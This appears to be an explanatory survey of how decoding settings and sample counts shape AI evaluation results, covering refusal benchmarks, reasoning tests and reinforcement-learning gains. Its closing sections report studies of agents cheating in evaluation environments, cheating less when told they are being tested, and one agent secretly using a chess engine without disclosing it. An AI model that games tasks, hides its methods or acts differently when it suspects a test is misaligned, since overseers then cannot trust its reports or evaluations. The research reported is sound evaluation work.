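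Suppose a model refuses prompt $i$ with probability $r_i$. Its overall refusal rate on $n$ prompts is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

One way to measure its consistency is the chance that two sampled answers to the same prompt are both refusals or both not, averaged over the prompts:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[r_i^2+(1-r_i)^2\right]$$

A model that refuses each prompt 80% of the time has $R=0.8$ and $C=0.68$. A model that always refuses 80% of the prompts and never refuses the other 20% also has $R=0.8$, but its $C$ is 1. Both models would score about 80% on a test that samples one answer per prompt.

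### The overall rate in SORRY-Bench

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on 440 requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of potentially unsafe content. They drew one answer per request, mostly at temperature 0.7, because commercial chat services sample by default. They trained a small model on human labels to judge whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. The fulfilment rate is the share of answers that did.

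Other refusal benchmarks use quite different temperatures. TrustLLM uses 1 for tasks where the model writes text. An early MLCommons benchmark uses 0.01, though its developers acknowledge that models may give more unsafe answers at higher temperatures. Xie and colleagues also cite 2023 research which found that decoding settings could weaken refusal in open models. They retested six models with greedy decoding to see how much their own decoding settings mattered.

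| Model | Fulfilment rate, temperature 0.7 | Fulfilment rate, greedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.23 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.35 | 0.36 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.18 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.32 | 0.37 | +0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | −0.03 |

They conclude that greedy decoding has no significant effect on refusal. They don't report a statistical test, but the conclusion looks reasonable. With 440 requests, the standard error from sampling one answer to each is at most about 2.2 percentage points for rates like these, so five of the six changes could be due to chance. Vicuna's change is a little large for that, but elsewhere in the paper its rate without greedy decoding is 0.35, which would reduce the change to two points.

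Four of the six models complied with harmful requests slightly more often under greedy decoding, so it didn't make them look safer as a group. Their ranking hardly changed. The instructions given with the request mattered more than the decoding rule. In a separate test of five models, adding a system prompt that stressed safety and helpfulness lowered the fulfilment rate by 8 to 16 points.

Xie and colleagues also ran the sampled test three times on 26 open-weights models and found little variation in the overall rates. But a model that fulfilled 22% of requests in each of two runs may not have fulfilled the same ones both times.

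### Twenty answers to each prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, looked at individual prompts. It used 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open-weights models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

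The table shows the share of answers that were refusals, and the share of prompts whose answers did not all get the same label.

| Model | Refusals | Label changed, all 20 answers | Label changed, 5 answers at temperature 0 | Label changed, 5 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
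| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen 3 8B refused most often, but its labels changed on slightly more prompts than any other model's. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee consistent refusals.

The range of 18% to 28% includes every prompt for which even one of the 20 answers was labeled differently from the rest. Those answers came from four temperatures, so the range doesn't describe any one setting. If a prompt is counted as unstable only when fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label, the range is 7% to 12%.

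Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, labels changed on 24.9% of prompts. The share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Larsen also measured how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of the five answers generated at the same temperature, this time using labels from a larger Llama model. The labels agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is already reliable under greedy decoding.

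This is true only for predicting another greedy answer. All five answers at temperature zero came from greedy decoding, and for 73.4% of the prompts their texts were identical. The 98.7% measures how repeatable the greedy results are, not how typical they are of sampled answers. Both agreement rates are also slightly too high, because the single answer is one of the five that determine the majority. A prompt that the model refuses exactly half the time would still show about 69% agreement.

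Answers were less consistent at temperature 1, but the share that fully complied was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. If so, the low figure does not reflect better judgement about what to refuse.

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and applied the 16-out-of-20 measure to each.

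| Category | Prompts | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

Larsen attributes this to the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. This seems plausible, though keyword sorting is crude and some categories are small. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on how many copyright requests a test contains, and it would be a mistake to apply them to requests about self-harm.

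Some of the label changes came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to 154 prompts, and the grader still gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts (5.8%). The same happened on only one of 643 Llama prompts. Labels changed on 9.2% of all Qwen 2.5 prompts at temperature zero, so the grader could account for more than half of those changes if it was about as inconsistent on the remaining prompts.

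Larsen also compared the two graders on the answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Labels changed on 26.8% of prompts overall, and on 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers that both graders had labelled the same way. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the models, though it doesn't isolate the grader's errors, because the answers that graders disagree about may be borderline.

### How the changes cancel

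An average can stay the same while its parts change, as long as the changes offset each other. The table below shows a hypothetical model's refusal rates for ten requests. The last three columns show three possible sampled runs.

| Request | Refusal rate | Greedy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 7 | 80% | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
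| 8 | 80% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| 9 | 40% | Complies | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 | 0% | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Total refusals | 8 on average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every run has eight refusals, but requests 7, 8 and 9 are each refused in some runs and complied with in others. With 20 sampled answers per request, all three would almost certainly show both labels. One researcher could then correctly report a steady refusal rate of 80%, and another could correctly report that labels changed on 30% of the requests.

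Real totals would vary more than those in the table. A sampled run has exactly eight refusals about half the time, and usually seven or nine otherwise. The refusal rate varies less in a larger test. With 44 copies of this set, or 440 requests, about 49 labels would change between two sampled runs, but total refusals would typically differ by only about seven, or 1.6 percentage points. This is why Xie and colleagues could find steady overall rates from one answer per request, even if many individual answers were unstable.

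The changes between two sampled runs cancel because they are equally likely to go either way. The changes between a greedy run and a sampled run cancel only if the greedy rounding errors offset each other. In the example, greedy decoding turns two refusal rates of 80% into 100% and request 9's rate of 40% into zero, so the errors sum to zero. If request 9 also had a refusal rate of 80% and a greedy refusal, greedy decoding would refuse nine requests and sampling would refuse 8.4 on average. The close match in SORRY-Bench therefore may not hold for models other than the six tested.

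Rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes some texts differ between repeated greedy runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that the refusal verdict changed on 1.0% to 4.3% of items between such runs, but these changes also very nearly cancelled out in the overall refusal rate.

### Failure rates and prompts without failures

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often models failed, both on average and on individual prompts. GPT-4o and three open-weights models answered 90 prompts about safety and security, with up to 100 answers per prompt. An answer counted as a failure if it was harmful, did not refuse when it should have, or was gibberish.

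GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B each had about the same average failure rate at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish (6.1% of answers) rather than harmful (1.3%), so the fall may have more to do with garbled greedy text than with refusal. Gemma's average was less stable in an earlier trial with different prompts, where it rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

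The comparison between models depended heavily on the definition of failure. At temperature 0, Gemma produced 4.3 times as many harmful answers as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11.4 when Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, and dropped to 2.5 when gibberish counted too.

Every model had fewer failure-free prompts under repeated sampling than in a test with three answers per prompt. This would happen even if the failure rates were identical, because more answers give more chances to fail. The share of failure-free prompts therefore means little without the number of answers per prompt.

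The rates for individual prompts can also help predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest rates grew predictably with the number of prompts tested. They used this pattern to forecast such failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. An average refusal rate could not support such a forecast, because it does not show how failures are spread over the prompts.

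Greedy decoding may be a better guide for prompts that a model answers harmlessly. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave seven open-weights models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should answer. For each prompt where the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful, they sampled ten more answers at temperature 2, far above the usual settings. Depending on the model, 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful.

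These figures are reassuring for that group of prompts, but they don't measure the models' general rates of harmful answers. The group probably contains many innocent questions, and it leaves out every prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding. The figures are therefore compatible with Scholten and colleagues' conclusion that greedy decoding gave a false impression of safety on harmful requests.

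### Frontier models

Most of these measurements come from small open-weights models. Outsiders can't repeat all of them on the leading commercial models, some of which don't accept temperature zero, but they can send those models the same request several times. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did this in August 2026 with six models at their default sampling settings.

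Jordan first gave each model 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests. Jordan then set aside the clearly harmful prompts and gave the model each of the others it had refused four more times, in new conversations. Two other models graded each answer, and Jordan kept a prompt in the analysis if the graders agreed on at least three of its four answers. The table shows how many of these prompts got both a refusal and a non-refusal.

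| Model | Prompts analysed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 462 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 15.0% |

So some inconsistency remains in much more capable models. But the prompts were mostly harmless ones that the models had refused, so the results provide little evidence about how consistently these models refuse dangerous requests. They are also not directly comparable with Larsen's results, which came from harmful prompts, with 20 answers to each.

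Four responses can also miss a lot of inconsistency. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, there is only about a 34% chance of seeing both outcomes in four tries. And if a model refused a prompt at first and then answered it in all four tries, the prompt doesn't count as mixed, even though the model's behaviour changed.

The rule for resolving disagreements between the graders affects the figures even more. Under other reasonable rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule every model's figure is between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore treats the percentages as rough orders of magnitude and warns against using them to rank the models.

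In a commercial product, refusals can come from a separate classifier as well as from the language model. On the original 7,664 prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a classifier run by the provider blocked another 794 requests. A user would experience both as refusals, but a different decoding rule could change only the ones the model wrote. Jordan left the blocked requests out of the analysis of repeated answers.

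## Reasoning ability and model rankings

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling often changes scores on reasoning tests, though it mostly left average refusal rates the same. A worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and one early token can determine whether the final answer is right. Compared with sampling, greedy decoding has raised some models' scores by more than 25 points and lowered others' by more than 15. It has also hidden an ability that many researchers thought base models lacked.

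### Reasoning behind the first token

Base models usually get multi-step questions wrong unless the prompt asks for the steps or includes worked examples. Many researchers concluded that the models could not reason without such prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) argues that this belief came from looking only at greedy answers.

Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, uses a plain prompt with the question and a cue to answer it:

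1. Find the ten most probable first tokens of the answer.
2. Start one answer with each of them and continue it greedily.
3. Measure the model's confidence in the final result of each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest confidence.

In one question, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. The correct total for 16 glasses is $64. These are some of the answers from Google's PaLM 2 Large.

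| Rank of first token | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | A worked calculation giving $64 | 0.994 |

The confidence measure is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the final result:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t})-p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

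Here $A$ is the set of positions that make up the result, such as the digits of "64", and $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the first- and second-ranked tokens at position $t$. The gap is small when the model guesses, because several digits have similar probabilities, and large after a written calculation, because one digit has nearly all the probability.

A majority vote would have returned the wrong answer here, $60. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, choosing the most probable of the ten texts got 37% right, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for the confidence rule. The table shows the results on the full GSM8K test.

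| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over 10 sampled answers | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One answer, with a prompt to reason in steps | 17.5% | 75.1% |

The best evidence that choosing among ten answers reveals an ability rather than adding one comes from questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. PaLM 2 Large got 57% right with greedy decoding, little better than chance, and 95% with the new method. The confidence rule does not use the correct answers, so it could not have reached 95% by choosing among ten random guesses. The model could recall that Nicolas Cage was born in 1964 and could tell that 1964 is even, but it answered reliably only if it wrote down the year first.

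However, ordinary sampling would have led researchers to the same belief as greedy decoding. Mistral-7B scored 7.5% on GSM8K with single answers sampled at temperature 0.7, which is below its greedy score. If the token that opens a worked solution has a probability of 1%, ten sampled answers would include it only about 10% of the time. Wang and Zhou's method always tries that token if it ranks in the top ten. So the old claim was roughly right about how base models usually answer a plain question, although it was wrong about what they can do.

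The method also helped less on longer problems. When PaLM 2 Large had to track whether a coin was heads up, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning appeared when a problem took one or two steps but was hard to find when it took three or more. They suggest that on these harder tasks, the model learns a procedure from worked examples in the prompt.

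Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in *GCoT-Decoding*, and its GSM8K score rose from 17.9% to 36.3%. The method made no difference when the model judged whether sentences about sport were plausible. They also found that the few most likely first tokens often lead to nearly identical wrong answers. Their own version spreads its ten attempts further down the ranking of first tokens. It scored 41.7% with Llama but did worse than the original method with Mistral-7B.

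### When greedy decoding scored higher

Greedy decoding long looked like the better choice for models trained to follow instructions, which usually write out their reasoning anyway. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with sampling on seven benchmarks, with 16 to 128 sampled answers per question. Greedy decoding scored higher on most of the benchmarks, often by a wide margin in programming and mathematics.

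The effect was small on tests with few possible answers. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, the two scores were within three points of each other for every model. Sampling did slightly better for six of seven models on AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of simpler requests and uses another model as the judge.

The gap varied a lot between models. If it had been the same for every model, even a large gap wouldn't have changed the ranking. The table shows three pairs of models that changed places. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding questions, many about programming, and a model's score is how often a judge prefers its answer to a baseline model's.

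| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Sampled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| | Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| | Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 18.4 |

Song and colleagues' example of a changed ranking, the Arena-Hard pair, is a mild one because a greedy gap of 0.2 points on 500 questions is a tie. Llama-3-8B was clearly ahead on these questions under sampling, where the gap of 2.3 points was about eight times its standard error over the 16 runs. The ranking changed more for the HumanEval pair, in which Llama-3-8B led by ten points under greedy decoding and trailed by four under sampling.

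All the sampled scores in the table come from temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. This setting is unfavourable for code because a single improbable token can break a program, and researchers who test code commonly use a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt. Llama-3-8B's 27-point drop from greedy decoding reflects what users would get at temperature 1, but it doesn't show that sampling in general lowers scores by that much.

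A higher greedy score does not necessarily mean better reasoning either. In one GSM8K problem, ten karate classes cost $60, and a boy's parents will stop paying if the classes he attends cost more than $10 each. The task is to find how many he can miss. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, which is correct, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the greedy solution reached 4 by calculating a price of $6 per class and subtracting that 6 from the ten classes, which makes no sense.

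*The Latent Bridge* (2026) found a similar reversal in video game agents that use a fast model guided by a slower one, through either text or internal numerical signals. In Seaquest, under greedy decoding, the agent with numerical signals scored 80 and the one with text scored 63. At temperature 1, they scored 135 and 143, a difference well within chance. Every greedy run with numerical signals scored exactly 80, so repeating the run added no information. In Space Invaders, greedy decoding made both kinds of guidance look very harmful, with scores of about 15 to 18 compared with 107 for the fast model alone. Under sampling, all three scored between 107 and 117.

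### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models reversed the usual advantage of greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scored the same trained models with greedy decoding and with sampling. Average scores differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, which writes fairly short solutions. For a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, greedy scores were 12 to 18 points lower because the model often repeated itself until it reached the output length limit.

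In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if a phrase 30 units long occurred at least 20 times. Several of the models were distilled, meaning developers trained them on text written by a larger model, the teacher.

| Model | Looping responses at low temperature |
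|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

Harder problems caused more loops. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Looping therefore removes many of the problems that best distinguish strong models from weak ones.

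If greedy decoding alone caused loops, the teacher would loop too. Pipis and colleagues trace the difference to what the smaller models failed to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student learns the easy restatement perfectly but can't tell which of five possible next steps is the right one. The best it can do is to divide the 70% equally among them:

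$$\frac{1-p}{n}=\frac{1-0.3}{5}=0.14$$

Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, with a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore chooses it, returns to the same decision, and chooses it again. Sampling leaves the loop 70% of the time but takes the right step only 14% of the time. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven tries on average to take the right one, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. This fits the finding that higher temperatures stop most loops but leave the students' answers longer than the teacher's.

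Loops can also form when no step is especially hard. If several next steps are equally good, small errors in training make one slightly more probable, and the same errors recur whenever a similar decision comes up. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. As in the repetitive GPT-2 texts, each repetition makes the next one more likely.

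Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason. The low greedy score reflects a real weakness of the smaller models, but it is a poor estimate of how many problems they solve at the settings their developers recommend.

### Why 64 answers per question

DeepSeek tested its reasoning models by averaging over sampled answers instead of decoding greedily. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it used a temperature of 0.6, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The average estimates how often a model answers correctly at those settings. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question for AIME and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 16 for two larger sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

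In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) checked whether so many answers per question were necessary. With 16 or fewer, scores for the same model differed by more than three points between runs. With 64, their AIME 2024 scores for four published models were within 1.5 points of the developers' figures.

Miller's variance formula gives about the same result. Suppose that $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single answer's score, averages 0.1 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The table shows how much the total score would then vary because of randomness in the answers alone.

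| Answers per problem | Standard deviation of the score | Standard deviation of the difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 16 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

With 16 answers per problem, about one pair of runs in seven would differ by more than three points, and many reported improvements are no larger than that. Wen and colleagues raised the AIME 2024 score of their own 14-billion-parameter model from 72.3 to 74.0 with reinforcement learning. A test with 16 answers per problem could easily have missed that gain or produced a similar one by chance, and even with 64 the evidence for it is only moderate. Sampling more answers also can't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

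*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that small differences in test conditions caused large changes in the scores of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and models built on them. As a result, other researchers often can't reproduce the improvements that developers claim.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts practice problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models new abilities or mostly makes them use existing ones more often. Tests that use greedy decoding can make a model seem to have gained a new ability when it is only using an existing one more often.

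*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyzes an extreme case mathematically. A simple model learns to calculate whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A share $q$ of its training examples show every intermediate step, and the rest give only the result. The model can learn the steps but can't learn to give the result without them, so its short answers are guesses. Greedy accuracy is no better than chance if $q$ is below one third and perfect if it is above.

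The threshold comes from the second token. The greedy text starts with the first step of the calculation, and a short answer matches that step half the time. After that token, continuing the calculation has a weight of $q$ and stopping has a weight of $(1-q)/2$, so continuing is more probable only if $q$ exceeds one third.

With $q=0.2$, a fifth of sampled answers contain the full calculation, and sampling is right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never produces the calculation and is right 50% of the time. After enough reinforcement learning, the greedy answer always contains the calculation and is always correct. A greedy test would show accuracy jumping from 50%, the level of guessing, to 100%, even though the model could already do the calculation before training.

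Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, found signs of the same effect in real models trained with GRPO, a common training method. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy score on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps. Before training, the model scored 12.7% on a separate set of 300 problems with greedy decoding and 31.5% at temperature 0.6, and 63% of its greedy answers fell into loops. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from a very low greedy starting score.

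A second method, which adjusted only about 40 tokens per training step, reached 63.6% just as quickly. In 38% of the answers it corrected, the change came in the first tenth of the text, mostly in opening tokens that stopped the model from repeating the question. Fan concludes that the whole gain came from fixing loops. This is probably too strong, because most of the corrections came later in the text. Also, 63.4% is about twice the sampled score before training, although these two scores come from different sets of problems.

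Under greedy decoding, 92% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's failures hit the length limit. A standard test marks such an answer wrong even if the model has nearly finished. Fan also scored the model after forcing it to state a result at the limit, which requires no training.

| | Standard test | Answer forced at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training, temperature 0.6 | 73.3% | 80.2% |
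| Gain from GRPO, in points | 1.0 to 5.5 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Lead over GRPO of a method that targets overlong answers, in points | 5.2 to 7.0 | −0.5 to 0.2 |

Forcing an answer raised the untrained model's score by 6.9 points, more than GRPO gained in any of the standard tests. Almost none of the gain from training then remained. GRPO had apparently taught the model to finish within the length limit. This is useful to anyone who runs the model with such a limit, but it is different from solving harder problems. The last row is weaker evidence because its first figure comes from greedy decoding and its second from temperature 0.6, so the decoding rule changed along with the treatment of unfinished answers.

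Sampling can exaggerate training gains too. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has no serious looping problem, for 150 steps. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 12.6 points at temperature 1 but only 4.2 points at temperature 0.6. Across five test sets, its greedy scores rose by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The trained model's score at temperature 0.6 was within 1.4 points of the original model's greedy score on every set, so using greedy decoding with the original model would have given most of the improvement without training. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts stayed at 83.6% on MATH-500 and fell by three points on a harder set.

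*Entropy Regularization* (2026) argues for greedy tests because sampled scores can rise even when a model has learned nothing about which token is right. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. If training only doubles every logit, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and the sampled score rises by nine points. The greedy choice stays the same because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

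A greedy score is worth reporting when training may only have concentrated a model's probabilities. It doesn't help with models that loop, because changing a few tokens can raise their greedy score far more than their sampled score. Comparing the trained and original models with both greedy decoding and sampling, with and without forced answers, would separate these effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, argues that a score means nothing without the method used to obtain it.

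Fan's results show how a test can overstate a gain. They provide little evidence about what much longer training does for large models, because the three trained models have only 1.5 billion parameters each and the longest run lasted 150 steps.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning to find which tokens account for the gain. Given the same text so far, the two models rank different tokens first at only about 4% of positions. A 5,000-token solution would still contain about 200 such positions, so the low percentage does not necessarily mean that training changes little. In Wang and Zhou's experiments, changing just the first token often turned a wrong guess into a correct worked solution.

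## From a reported result to a claim about the model

A score on a reasoning test depends on the decoding rule, the length limit and much else besides the model, but readers usually want to know about the model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI safety test like a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. To get from "the model did X in our test" to "the model does X", a reader needs four premises:

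1. We know how the testers decoded the answers.
2. That setting matches the use the claim is about.
3. The test had enough answers, of the right kind, for the claim.
4. The conclusion also holds at other reasonable settings.

A narrow claim needs less. "At temperature zero, the model refused this request" requires only that we know the setting.

### Objections to the premises

Even if the testers used the provider's default temperature, readers need to know its value to repeat the test after the default changes, or to compare two models with different defaults. They can do without it if the claim is only about the product on the day of the test, since most users get the default too.

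Settings other than temperature also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing set-up alone could change coding agents' scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. Published descriptions of how a test was run can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the card described a grading change that the published runs had not used.

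A stronger objection to requiring that the setting match the use is that sampled results depend on temperature too, so sampling may be no closer to the truth about a model than greedy decoding. In the six-answer example, where the temperature changes the probabilities of each token, the model refuses 20% of the time at temperature 1, 28% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.2. Temperature 1 has the advantage of leaving the model's probabilities unchanged, but if a company runs its assistant at 0.2, users will see more than twice as many refusals as a test at temperature 1 would find. Sampling therefore doesn't guarantee a representative result, and a greedy test is the right one for an assistant that decodes greedily.

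The prompt also has to match the intended use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that the model recognises as a test will understate how often it cheats, whatever the temperature.

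cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The card offers little or no estimate, cheema argues, of how its behaviour changed as a result.

The number of answers a test needs depends on the claim. A few samples usually show what a model typically does with one prompt, and one sampled answer to each of several hundred prompts gives a decent average. Studying rare behaviour takes far more samples. For some claims, a few runs are enough when the effect is large.

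Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that the task would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never mentioned it in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability", asking the model to rely on its own reasoning, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five runs. With 95% confidence for each figure, the rate of engine use was at least 86% before the change and at most 45% after it, so the definition clearly made a difference. But Hoang also writes that Astra "stopped using" the engine, which five runs are too few to show.

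Nobody can test every reasonable setting, and each one costs money. But testers only need to cover the settings their readers are likely to use, and a check on part of the benchmark may be enough. Garcia-Lorite and Merino accept that their results apply only to the model, prompt and configuration they used, and that anything more general needs new tests. Researchers can still report a conclusion that fails at another setting if they state the setting where it held. For example, "GPT-2 wrote more toxic ten-token texts about women at temperature 1.0" is a good finding, even though the direction reversed at 0.6.

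### Cheating scores and system cards

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The article describes a safety test, at its simplest, as a check of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. For a model that samples its answers, the result is a rate, so a reader also needs to know how many runs the testers made, at what settings, and how uncertain the result is. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department for an international network of evaluators, asks for enough information that people can understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

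Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker clearly defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its front page gives no temperature or margin of error, but links to separate pages on the benchmarks and methods. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times.

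| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. If the other models' margins are similar, we can't tell from the scores whether Astra cheats less than Sol, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is doubtful too. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance.

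Five runs are too few to estimate an agent's cheating rate on a variant precisely. If the agent never cheats in those five runs, its rate could still be as high as 45%. Many variants together can give a good average, but an average of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats 4% of the time in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. A company choosing an agent would want to know which. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, so readers can check.

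The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark from peralice's group, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating came from only two environments. Both results can be correct, but neither gives the overall cheating rate of either model.

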